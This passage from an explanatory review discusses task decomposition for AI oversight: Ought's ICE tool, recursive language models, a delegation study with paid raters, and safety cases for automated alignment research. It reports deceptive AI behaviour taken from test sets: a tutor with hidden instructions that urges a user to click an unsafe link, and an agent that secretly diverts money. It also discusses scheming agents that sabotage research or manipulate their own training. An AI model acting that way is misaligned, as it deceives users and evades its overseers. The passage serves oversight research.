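Hiding information can also make a model look more independent than it is. In another test, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a related question. A model that ignored those opinions should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers didn't count the higher rate as better faithfulness, because the model was openly trying to match the user's views and its sub-questions probably failed to pass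 on enough information about them.

### Finding the step that failed

Ought returned to decomposition, using language models instead of human workers. Reppert and colleagues improved programs that answered questions about research papers for Elicit, by then a research assistant. They started with a simple program, ran it on papers for which they had the right answers, and looked for mistakes. For each mistake, they read the inputs and outputs of each step until they found the step at fault. They then split that step further, gave it more context or reworded its instructions, and ran the program again.

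Ought built a tool for this called the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE. It records every call to a language model and shows the calls in a browser as an expandable tree. A developer can open any call to read its exact input and output, or list all calls of the same kind to compare them.

One question was whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The original program ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance and answered from the top one. It was wrong about 14 of 48 trials, and all 14 had used a placebo. The developers found from the program's records that it had not selected the paragraph that said so most clearly, so they had the model consider every paragraph separately. A fixed rule then gave the answer "no" if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, and otherwise "yes" if any paragraph indicated that there was one. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

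As a second approach, the new program identified the groups in the trial and asked whether one looked like a placebo group. In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the placebo came in an identical bottle, but the model answered that participants could tell which group they were in, so this approach returned "unclear". The final answer was still right because the paragraphs supplied it, so the faulty step would not have been visible from the program's score alone.

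The gains on new papers were large:

| Task | Original program | Refined program | Items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
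| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

For the last task, the developers reused the program they had refined for the questions about experiments and participants, so the improvements weren't limited to medical papers. But the placebo result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on whether there was a placebo, though only 10% on describing it.

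Adding context to a step could also reduce accuracy. When a model rewrote paragraphs so that they made sense alone, the program's accuracy on whether participants stuck to the treatment was 54%, down from 61% without the rewriting, because the additions introduced noise. The same rewriting raised accuracy at identifying experiments from 55% to 65%.

As a measure of what models can do, these results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, fewer than many research papers contain, and most of the improvements helped it use a long text. The inspection method is still relevant, but the people who inspected the steps had written the program and always knew the right answer. Ought showed that a developer who knows an answer is wrong can trace the mistake, but a person who relies on the answer usually doesn't know it is wrong.

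### Models that call themselves on parts of a long text

Models now accept much longer texts, but they still tend to get worse as the text grows. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, deal with this by letting a model decide how to split its own input. (Here, "recursive" means that a model calls a model, not that debaters follow a disputed subclaim.)

The text is stored outside the model's context, in a programming environment. At first the model receives only a description of the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls. The code stores the answers from those calls, and the model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints. Unlike the OpenAI program that cut novels into passages of fixed length, the model can choose a different split for every task.

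In the OOLONG test, the model gets a long list of questions and must determine, for example, whether questions about "entities" are more common than another type. The code can send each question to a model for a label and then count the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must answer questions about pairs of entries in such a list, so the work grows much faster as the list gets longer.

With GPT-5 writing the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls, the scores were:

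| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the document task because the documents didn't fit in its context. On that task and the questions about code, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code. Separate calls mattered more on the OOLONG tasks, where the model had to understand almost every line. Without separate calls, it had to guess labels from keywords.

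More levels don't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, another model in the study, scored 48 on OOLONG with one level but 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the code it wrote, which spread to the sub-calls. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) found that Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. Wang ran only 20 questions, once per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

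In one of Wang's failure cases, DeepSeek v3.2, using two levels of calls, had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a long document. It replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, not the ones in the document. A reader could not tell from the answer alone that the model had stopped using the document.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can also gain from splitting problems. On a test of long problems made of linked sub-problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could write code and make sub-calls, and 65.6% when it also had instructions on how to decompose the problems. In mathematics, however, code and sub-calls lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6% without the instructions and raised it to 32.0% with them. The code may account for much of the improvement, so the test doesn't isolate the value of separate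 contexts.

These scores also don't show whether reasoning models still need separate contexts to be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. If this result holds more widely, separate contexts have less unfaithfulness to remove in reasoning models.

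Separate calls on a long text don't necessarily hide a misleading hint from the model. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues give their models, the code often repeats the user's whole question in every sub-call. For one question, about whether Gryffindor won the House Cup because they led, each call contains the whole question and a section of the book, so every call includes the suggested explanation. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter design, where each call starts a new context with only the sub-question and returns only its answer, so anything the sub-question leaves out is hidden from the call.

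### What a person can check

Separate calls leave a record that a person can inspect. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model is given only the current call, while the complete sequence contains every sub-question and answer. But the record may be far too long to read. Zhang and colleagues had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it otherwise made thousands for basic tasks.

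A person can check such a record without reading it all if code combines the answers in a simple way. Suppose a model labels 1,000 questions, finds 650 about entities and 350 of another type, and concludes that entities are more common. The person can read the few lines of counting code and check some labels at random. As in the example of the published papers, this works well when the margin is wide. Here, at least 150 labels would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Spot checks would be almost useless if the count were 501 to 499, because a single wrong label could make the conclusion false.

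When a model combines the answers itself, the person also has to check that step. Reppert and colleagues cite research in which models got about 40% of questions wrong despite answering all the sub-questions correctly. A reader of the vampire example could catch this kind of mistake, because the sub-answers don't support "in dark places". It is harder to catch that a hint prompted the question about Abdul-Jabbar's birth name, because the record wouldn't show this.

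A person with time to check only a few steps would also want to know which ones the answer depends on. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests of a whole chain of thought don't show how much the model relies on each step, so some researchers test steps individually. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts specific steps and also examines the model's internal states.

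The accuracy and faithfulness scores don't measure whether people make better decisions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether faithful reasoning helps people detect bad behaviour that they would miss by looking only at the answer. Reppert and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from experiments in which seeing how a model answered sub-questions helped participants judge when its answer to the main question was right.

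## Sending only the doubtful sub-questions to people

One way to choose which sub-answers a person should check is to use the model's stated confidence in each. If that confidence is reliable, people can spend their time on the few sub-answers that are likely to be wrong. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tested this with paid raters in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The hope, which *Human-AI Complementarity* set out in 2024, is that people and models together can judge better than either alone because they have different strengths and weaknesses.

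### How the delegation worked

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions with known answers from nine sources. The questions cover facts, comprehension of long stories, puzzles, hard academic problems, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times and gave its confidence each time.

The researchers dropped one source because the model got nearly everything in it right. From the others they took the questions on which the model was least confident, generally the bottom tenth of each source. This left 191 questions, of which 69 served to tune the method and 122 to test it. Each question then went through four steps:

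1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into sub-questions, about nine on average.
2. It answers each sub-question and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A rater sees the question, all the sub-questions and the model's answers. The rater must answer every sub-question on which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combines the sub-answers into a final answer.

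On average, raters had to answer fewer than two of the nine sub-questions. But they could see the whole decomposition, without the context limit that Ought imposed on its judges. The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving people less to do, not less to read. It also leaves the final answer to the model.

For comparison, other raters saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a short explanation, before giving their own answer. A third group worked without help.

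### Results by type of question

The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each method got right. Usually three people worked on a question, and the majority answer counted.

| Source | Questions | Unaided people | Delegation | People shown two answers | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
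| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 47 | 46 |

Delegation beat unaided people by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains amount to two, four and two questions, so even the largest could be luck. If delegation changed only four results on QuALITY and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

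The paper's main text reports a gain of zero points on the deception questions, but delegation got none of the 17 right, while unaided people got nine. Without these questions, delegation would be slightly ahead, with 36 right out of 105, compared with 34 for each of the other groups of people and 32 for the model.

FACTS Search suits delegation because many of its questions are chains of separate facts. One is about who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A rater can look up the year and then the election, and neither search requires judging the whole question. Nearly half of the sub-questions from this source went to raters, by far the largest share of any source.

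GPQA Diamond had the opposite problem. Most of its questions required raters to weigh several expert-level constraints together, such as when working out a molecule's structure. The one question answered correctly was about a chemical synthesis that proceeds in a fixed order. The fall from six right answers to one may overstate the damage, because the correct choice was always listed first and unaided people picked the first option unusually often. But the model alone also did better than delegation.

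On some logic puzzles, the decomposition left out the hard part. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00, but it never created a sub-question for working out which statements could be true together. It left that step to the final call, where no rater could help.

### Copying the model's suggestions

Showing people two answers produced the best overall score, mostly because raters accepted good suggestions. When the model's own answer was right, individual raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong.

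On the questions the model got wrong, accuracy with delegation was 20.5%, hardly different from accuracy without it. Xu and colleagues suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because raters answer the sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe the interface as displaying the model's answer to each sub-question, so it is unclear whether delegation makes people more independent of the model.

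### Stories that raters hardly had to judge

The 30 QuALITY questions produced about 208 sub-questions, but only about one fell below the confidence threshold, so people answered almost none of them. The gain on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence that people understand a long story better when they answer questions about parts of it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the decomposition itself helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages and characters. A simpler explanation that fits the numbers equally well is that the model reads long stories better than hurried raters do. Unaided people had to find the answer in the full story, whereas under delegation the model answered nearly every part and then wrote the final answer. Delegation got 10 of the 16 test questions right, the same number as the model without any raters. The 25-point gain may therefore reflect only the model's reading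 ability, and it isn't evidence that checking pieces makes people better judges.

### A conversation about cats and beans

For the deception questions, raters read a transcript and decided whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor has secret instructions to get the user to do something unsafe, such as open a dubious link. An invented conversation shows how a decomposition can miss this behaviour.

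A user asks the tutor how to keep cats out of a vegetable bed, and the tutor recommends wire mesh and orange peel. The user then asks when to sow beans. The tutor replies "after the last frost" and adds a link to a free planting calendar. When the user mentions that the browser flags the site as unsafe, the tutor says browsers do this with every small gardening site and tells the user to click through.

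There are at least two ways to split the question of whether the tutor's behaviour is suspicious:

| Sub-questions about gardening | Sub-questions about the tutor's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Does wire mesh keep cats off a vegetable bed? | What does the tutor urge the user to do? |
| Does orange peel deter cats? | Does the user need the link in order to grow beans? |
| When should the user sow beans? | How does the tutor respond to the browser's warning? |

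A model can answer all the gardening questions correctly and confidently, so none of them goes to a rater. Yet the answers would be the same if the tutor had never sent the link. If D means that the tutor is deceiving the user and S stands for the answers about gardening, then

P(D | S) = P(D).

GPT-5-mini made this mistake with a real transcript in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. It wrote ten sub-questions about topics like weeds, groundcover and cat deterrents. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account while doing office work. The model wrote 14 sub-questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all with high confidence.

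The decomposition came closer in Web of Lies, where an assistant may defend a false answer to a factual question. The model checked the false claim, but the two sub-questions it passed to raters were about sources and alternative motives, not about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

Raters who noticed the deception anyway had no direct way to report it, because they could see the original question but could answer only the sub-questions. Unaided people answered four Web of Lies questions correctly, and delegation produced the wrong answer on all four.

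A score of zero on 17 yes-or-no questions is still surprising. Random guesses would all be wrong only once in about 131,000 attempts. A model that always answered "not suspicious" would be right about every harmless transcript. About a third of the transcripts in the three full sets were harmless, though the proportion among these 17 may have been different. One possible explanation is that some of the final answers were summaries of the gardening advice instead of "yes" or "no". In that case, repeating the original question in the last step would easily fix part of the failure.

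### Confident mistakes

Even when the sub-questions cover the right points, the method can fail if the model gives high confidence to wrong sub-answers. On some GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini gave every sub-answer a confidence of at least 0.90 and sent none to the raters, but the final answer was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tested using the model's confidence to choose between a person's answer and the model's answer to a whole question. Confidence was useless for this on the deception sets. The model was more confident about a transcript it judged correctly than about one it judged incorrectly only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Moving the confidence threshold can't fix this, because the model is wrong about as often when it is confident as when it is doubtful.

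Unaided people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions from all eight sources. A rule based on the confidence of both the people and the model sent only nine of those 85 to people. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, while a perfect choice between the person's and the model's answer on each question would have reached 77.8%.

People also had something to add on deception. On the full Hidden Agenda test set, they were slightly more accurate than the model and made different mistakes. They noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. Under delegation, only 4% of the Hidden Agenda sub-questions and 2% of those from SHADE-Arena went to a rater.

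### Stating the purpose of every sub-question

Among other remedies, Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write sub-questions about the assistant's conduct and requiring it to include the step that decides the answer. They also propose keeping the conversation whole and asking people, section by section, whether anything seems suspicious.

Shi and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, tested a revised method on 3,957 new questions. The model, now Gemini 3 Flash, first states the overall objective and explains how each sub-question relates to it. It then answers each sub-question several times and uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence. After the rater answers the doubtful sub-questions, the model either splits the unresolved ones further or writes a final answer, which the rater reviews.

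Deception scores no longer collapsed. On SHADE-Arena, accuracy was about 72% with delegation and 61% for unaided people, though Gemini alone also scored about 72%. Over all questions, accuracy was 64.5% with delegation and 62.5% without. But delegation lost its earlier advantage on FACTS Search, where it scored 76.7% and unaided people scored 80.4%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one used only questions that GPT-5-mini found doubtful. Shi and colleagues also can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, so the differences may partly reflect who took part.

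Despite the small overall gain, people using delegation were right only 21.8% of the time on questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for unaided people, and this loss matters more for oversight. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

In one case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unaided raters chose reply A, which the person in the original conversation had also preferred. In its decomposition, the model asked which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and which was better overall, and answered "B" both times. All three raters who saw the decomposition chose B. The two sub-answers probably reflect a single preference of the model's rather than separate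 evidence. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing protocols can't recombine uncertain subtasks that are correlated in this way.

Raters can reach a wrong answer even when the sub-questions ask only for facts that anyone could look up. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. The model correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the raters saw only its sub-questions, some with answers already filled in. Three raters each started from a different filled-in answer and arrived at a different wrong director. To answer correctly, someone still had to choose the right musician and producer to start from.

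Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they do. They suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. Under delegation, this would mean leaving the sub-answers blank until the rater has tried the sub-questions, which would lose much of the time delegation is meant to save.

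## Assessing an AI system's safety from separately judged findings

Anyone can look up when a film director was born, but nobody can look up whether a new AI system is safe enough to use. People may soon have to decide this from research done mostly by AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper of May 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, considers how that could go wrong. It imagines a series of AI agents, each of which helps researchers find out whether the next one is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

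P(the next agent is not scheming | the evidence).

An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An assessment of the risk that a new agent is scheming might be a detailed argument, a risk report or one person's judgment. It has to show a low risk before anyone uses the agent, and it has to be calibrated. If a hundred calibrated assessments each put the risk at 1%, about one of the hundred agents will be scheming.

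The paper assumes that the agents doing the research may make honest mistakes but aren't sabotaging it. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes. But people who wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe may discover their mistake only after the system has caused a catastrophe.

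### Sub-questions that remain matters of judgment

Here is an invented example. Researchers train a small model to hide a goal, and build a detector that recognises the hidden goal from the model's internal states 95% of the time. They run the detector on the new agent and it finds nothing. A reviewer could split the question of what this shows into four:

- Does the code do what the researchers say it does?
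- Did the detector catch the small model 95% of the time?
- Did it find nothing in the new agent?
- How relevant is the experiment to whether the new agent is scheming?

Experts can settle the first three by checking the code and the records. They may reasonably disagree on the fourth, because a goal that researchers trained into a small model may leave different traces from one that a large agent developed by itself. Splitting the fourth question again produces sub-questions that are no easier, such as "How similar would the traces be?" Giving the new agent a chance to do serious harm would be an unsafe way to find out.

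*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the relevance of an experiment as an example of a sub-question that still requires judgment. If the judge is wrong about the relevance, every assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too. Ought's judges disagreed even about single steps of arguments about films, where reading the full review could settle the matter.

According to the paper, decomposition helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. It reports no experiment that tests this for alignment research. The nearest evidence, from the studies with paid raters, is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* attributes the failures on graduate-level science questions to gaps in the raters' knowledge, not to the structure of the questions, and suggests recruiting experts. Splitting a question doesn't give a judge the knowledge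 needed to answer the parts.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about experimental work. He thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a reason to trust experts on the first three questions about the detector, but a weaker reason to trust them on the fourth. Carlsmith also thinks some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

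Researchers could test the condition with questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts can't. If non-experts judged the parts correctly more often than the whole, the condition would hold at least for those questions.

### Nine findings and one assumption

Even correct verdicts on the parts can produce a wrong assessment if the parts tend to fail together. Suppose nine findings each have an 80% chance of being right, and the assessment follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five findings are wrong. The probability of this is

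Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

which is about 2%. (C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k findings out of nine.) If all nine instead rest on one assumption that has an 80% chance of being true, and are right or wrong with it, the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

A judge who sees one finding can't tell which case applies, because that finding has an 80% chance of being right either way. All nine judges can do their work perfectly without anyone noticing that the findings share an assumption.

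The difference is much larger when someone turns the findings into a probability. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. One favourable finding makes the odds 4 to 1 that it isn't. Nine independent findings make the odds 4⁹ to 1, or 262,144 to 1. If the nine findings share one assumption, they count as a single finding, and the odds are only 4 to 1. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a similar example of ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how agents behave.

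Some readers of the paper expect reviewers to allow for hidden errors by trusting AI research less. Much of the research would then be wasted, but it wouldn't create false confidence. Lower trust prevents false confidence only if reviewers discount the findings as a group. If they instead treat each finding as 60% reliable and independent of the others, nine favourable findings give odds of 1.5⁹ to 1, or about 38 to 1, that the agent isn't scheming. If all nine depend on the same assumption, the odds should be 1.5 to 1.

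Shared assumptions have the opposite effect when an argument needs every finding to be right:

| | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the nine findings are right | 98% | 80% |
| Chance that all nine are right | 13% | 80% |

The paper's condition isn't enough to make decomposition worthwhile. A judge who is right about the whole question 60% of the time and about each of nine parts 80% of the time meets the condition. But if the judge's errors are independent, all nine verdicts will be right only 13% of the time.

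*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a real argument of this kind, a small part of a safety case. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a given setting. This part was about how quickly a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline, and it had seven components, all necessary. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, and that sum is an upper limit on the total doubt however the errors are linked. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

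### How often AI judges are wrong together

Several studies have measured how far AI models share errors. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

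n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With n = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Its majority was right about 72% of 1,000 items, compared with a predicted 94% if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six votes. This comparison may make people look more accurate than they are, because other people's answers also determined what counted as correct.

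Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each correctly chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

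These were short questions with known answers, so the figures may not apply to research papers. But they show that agreement between models from different companies can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

### A safety case that relies on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, divides the safety question in a different way. It concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre and sends back something like a paper. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and would have to defend four claims:

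1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on counting. Suppose successful sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the company resets the data centre. If at most 1% of actions are bad, the agent can take only ten, which is too few even if it chooses the worst possible ones. (These numbers are invented.)

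The second claim depends most directly on the human judge. Like other recursive debates, this one is a less laborious way to reach the answer judges would give if they ruled on the full tree of arguments, so it reproduces any systematic mistakes they make. In practice, a model would imitate the judges, so the developer must also show that the imitation is accurate. The sketch treats random mistakes as harmless because they should average out during training.

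The third claim depends on the same judges, because their verdicts also guide the continued training. The fourth uses the error rate from the other claims. If a shared bias meant that 10% of actions were bad instead of 1%, the agent could take 100 bad actions, and the counting argument would also fail. One mistaken assumption about the judges can therefore undermine three of the four claims.

The sketch also assumes that the debate protocol makes honest answers the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power and keeps obfuscated arguments from winning. For this, it relies on prover-estimator debate, which is useful only if the arguments are stable. The developer also needs evidence that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding strong arguments so that training won't reward them. The sketch offers no established way to get that evidence or to show that the arguments are stable.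 It concludes that the safety case isn't strong with current techniques.

Combining debate with independent arguments, such as tests of the agent's behaviour, might make up for flaws in each. If any one of three independent arguments would be enough and each has an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one is sound. If all three share a single point of failure, that chance is 80%.

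*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which shares three authors with the sketch, argues that existing debate protocols are unsuitable for evaluating overall safety assessments, because debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, while an assessment has to combine uncertain findings whose errors are correlated. The two papers are compatible, because the sketch uses debate to check the agent's answers and actions. Debate could make individual findings more reliable, but people would still need a way to combine them.

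### Looking for shared mistakes

One remedy is to add a sub-question about the links between findings. A judge could read only the assumptions, data and methods behind each finding and look for any that repeat. If nine findings relied on the same theory, this judge would see it listed nine times. The judge, or a model, could then draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others.

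This works only for links that somebody can identify, and comparing findings in pairs isn't enough. Suppose that exactly one of the nine findings is wrong 52% of the time, two are wrong 37.3% of the time, and five are wrong 10.7% of the time, with the wrong ones chosen at random. Each finding is still right 80% of the time, and the errors of any two are independent. But the majority is wrong nearly 11% of the time, instead of the 2% it would be if all nine errors were independent of one another.

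The links between findings can also change. Before 2008, analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together, and those estimates proved too low when prices fell. Similarly, many safety findings could stop being true at once if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training.

Researchers have tried correcting for shared errors in panels of AI judges, with limited success. Kohli weighted votes by how the judges' errors were correlated. On one set of questions, this closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, but on another it did worse than a simple majority vote. Hossain and colleagues found that no fixed rule they tested worked best for every pattern of shared errors. When they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule for each of eight fact-checking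 datasets, the choice was a simple majority vote every time. Both studies could measure errors because they used questions with known answers, but known answers are scarce when the question is whether an advanced agent is scheming.

Another remedy is to have someone read the whole case. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, first inside the company and then outside it, to look for flaws in the complete argument. They cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed this partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it did not involve reading thousands of AI-written papers.

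*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few outputs that people can read. The score depends on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those outputs. The paper reports no test of this. A good score wouldn't show that the original conclusions were right, since a perfect condensation of papers that share a false assumption would lead to the same false conclusion. But a person might notice the assumption more easily in a few papers than in thousands.

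The same paper suggests an experiment in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. Giving some reviewers single papers and others all of them would show how much it helps to read the whole collection.

A third possibility is to vary the sources of evidence. Using models from different companies is the easiest way, but it isn't reliable. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers. Mixing strong and weak models did more to make the votes independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models from different companies scored 93.3% by themselves.

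Including people can also make the errors more varied. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of models and those of people working without AI help, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. People who had AI help corrected fewer of the models' mistakes.
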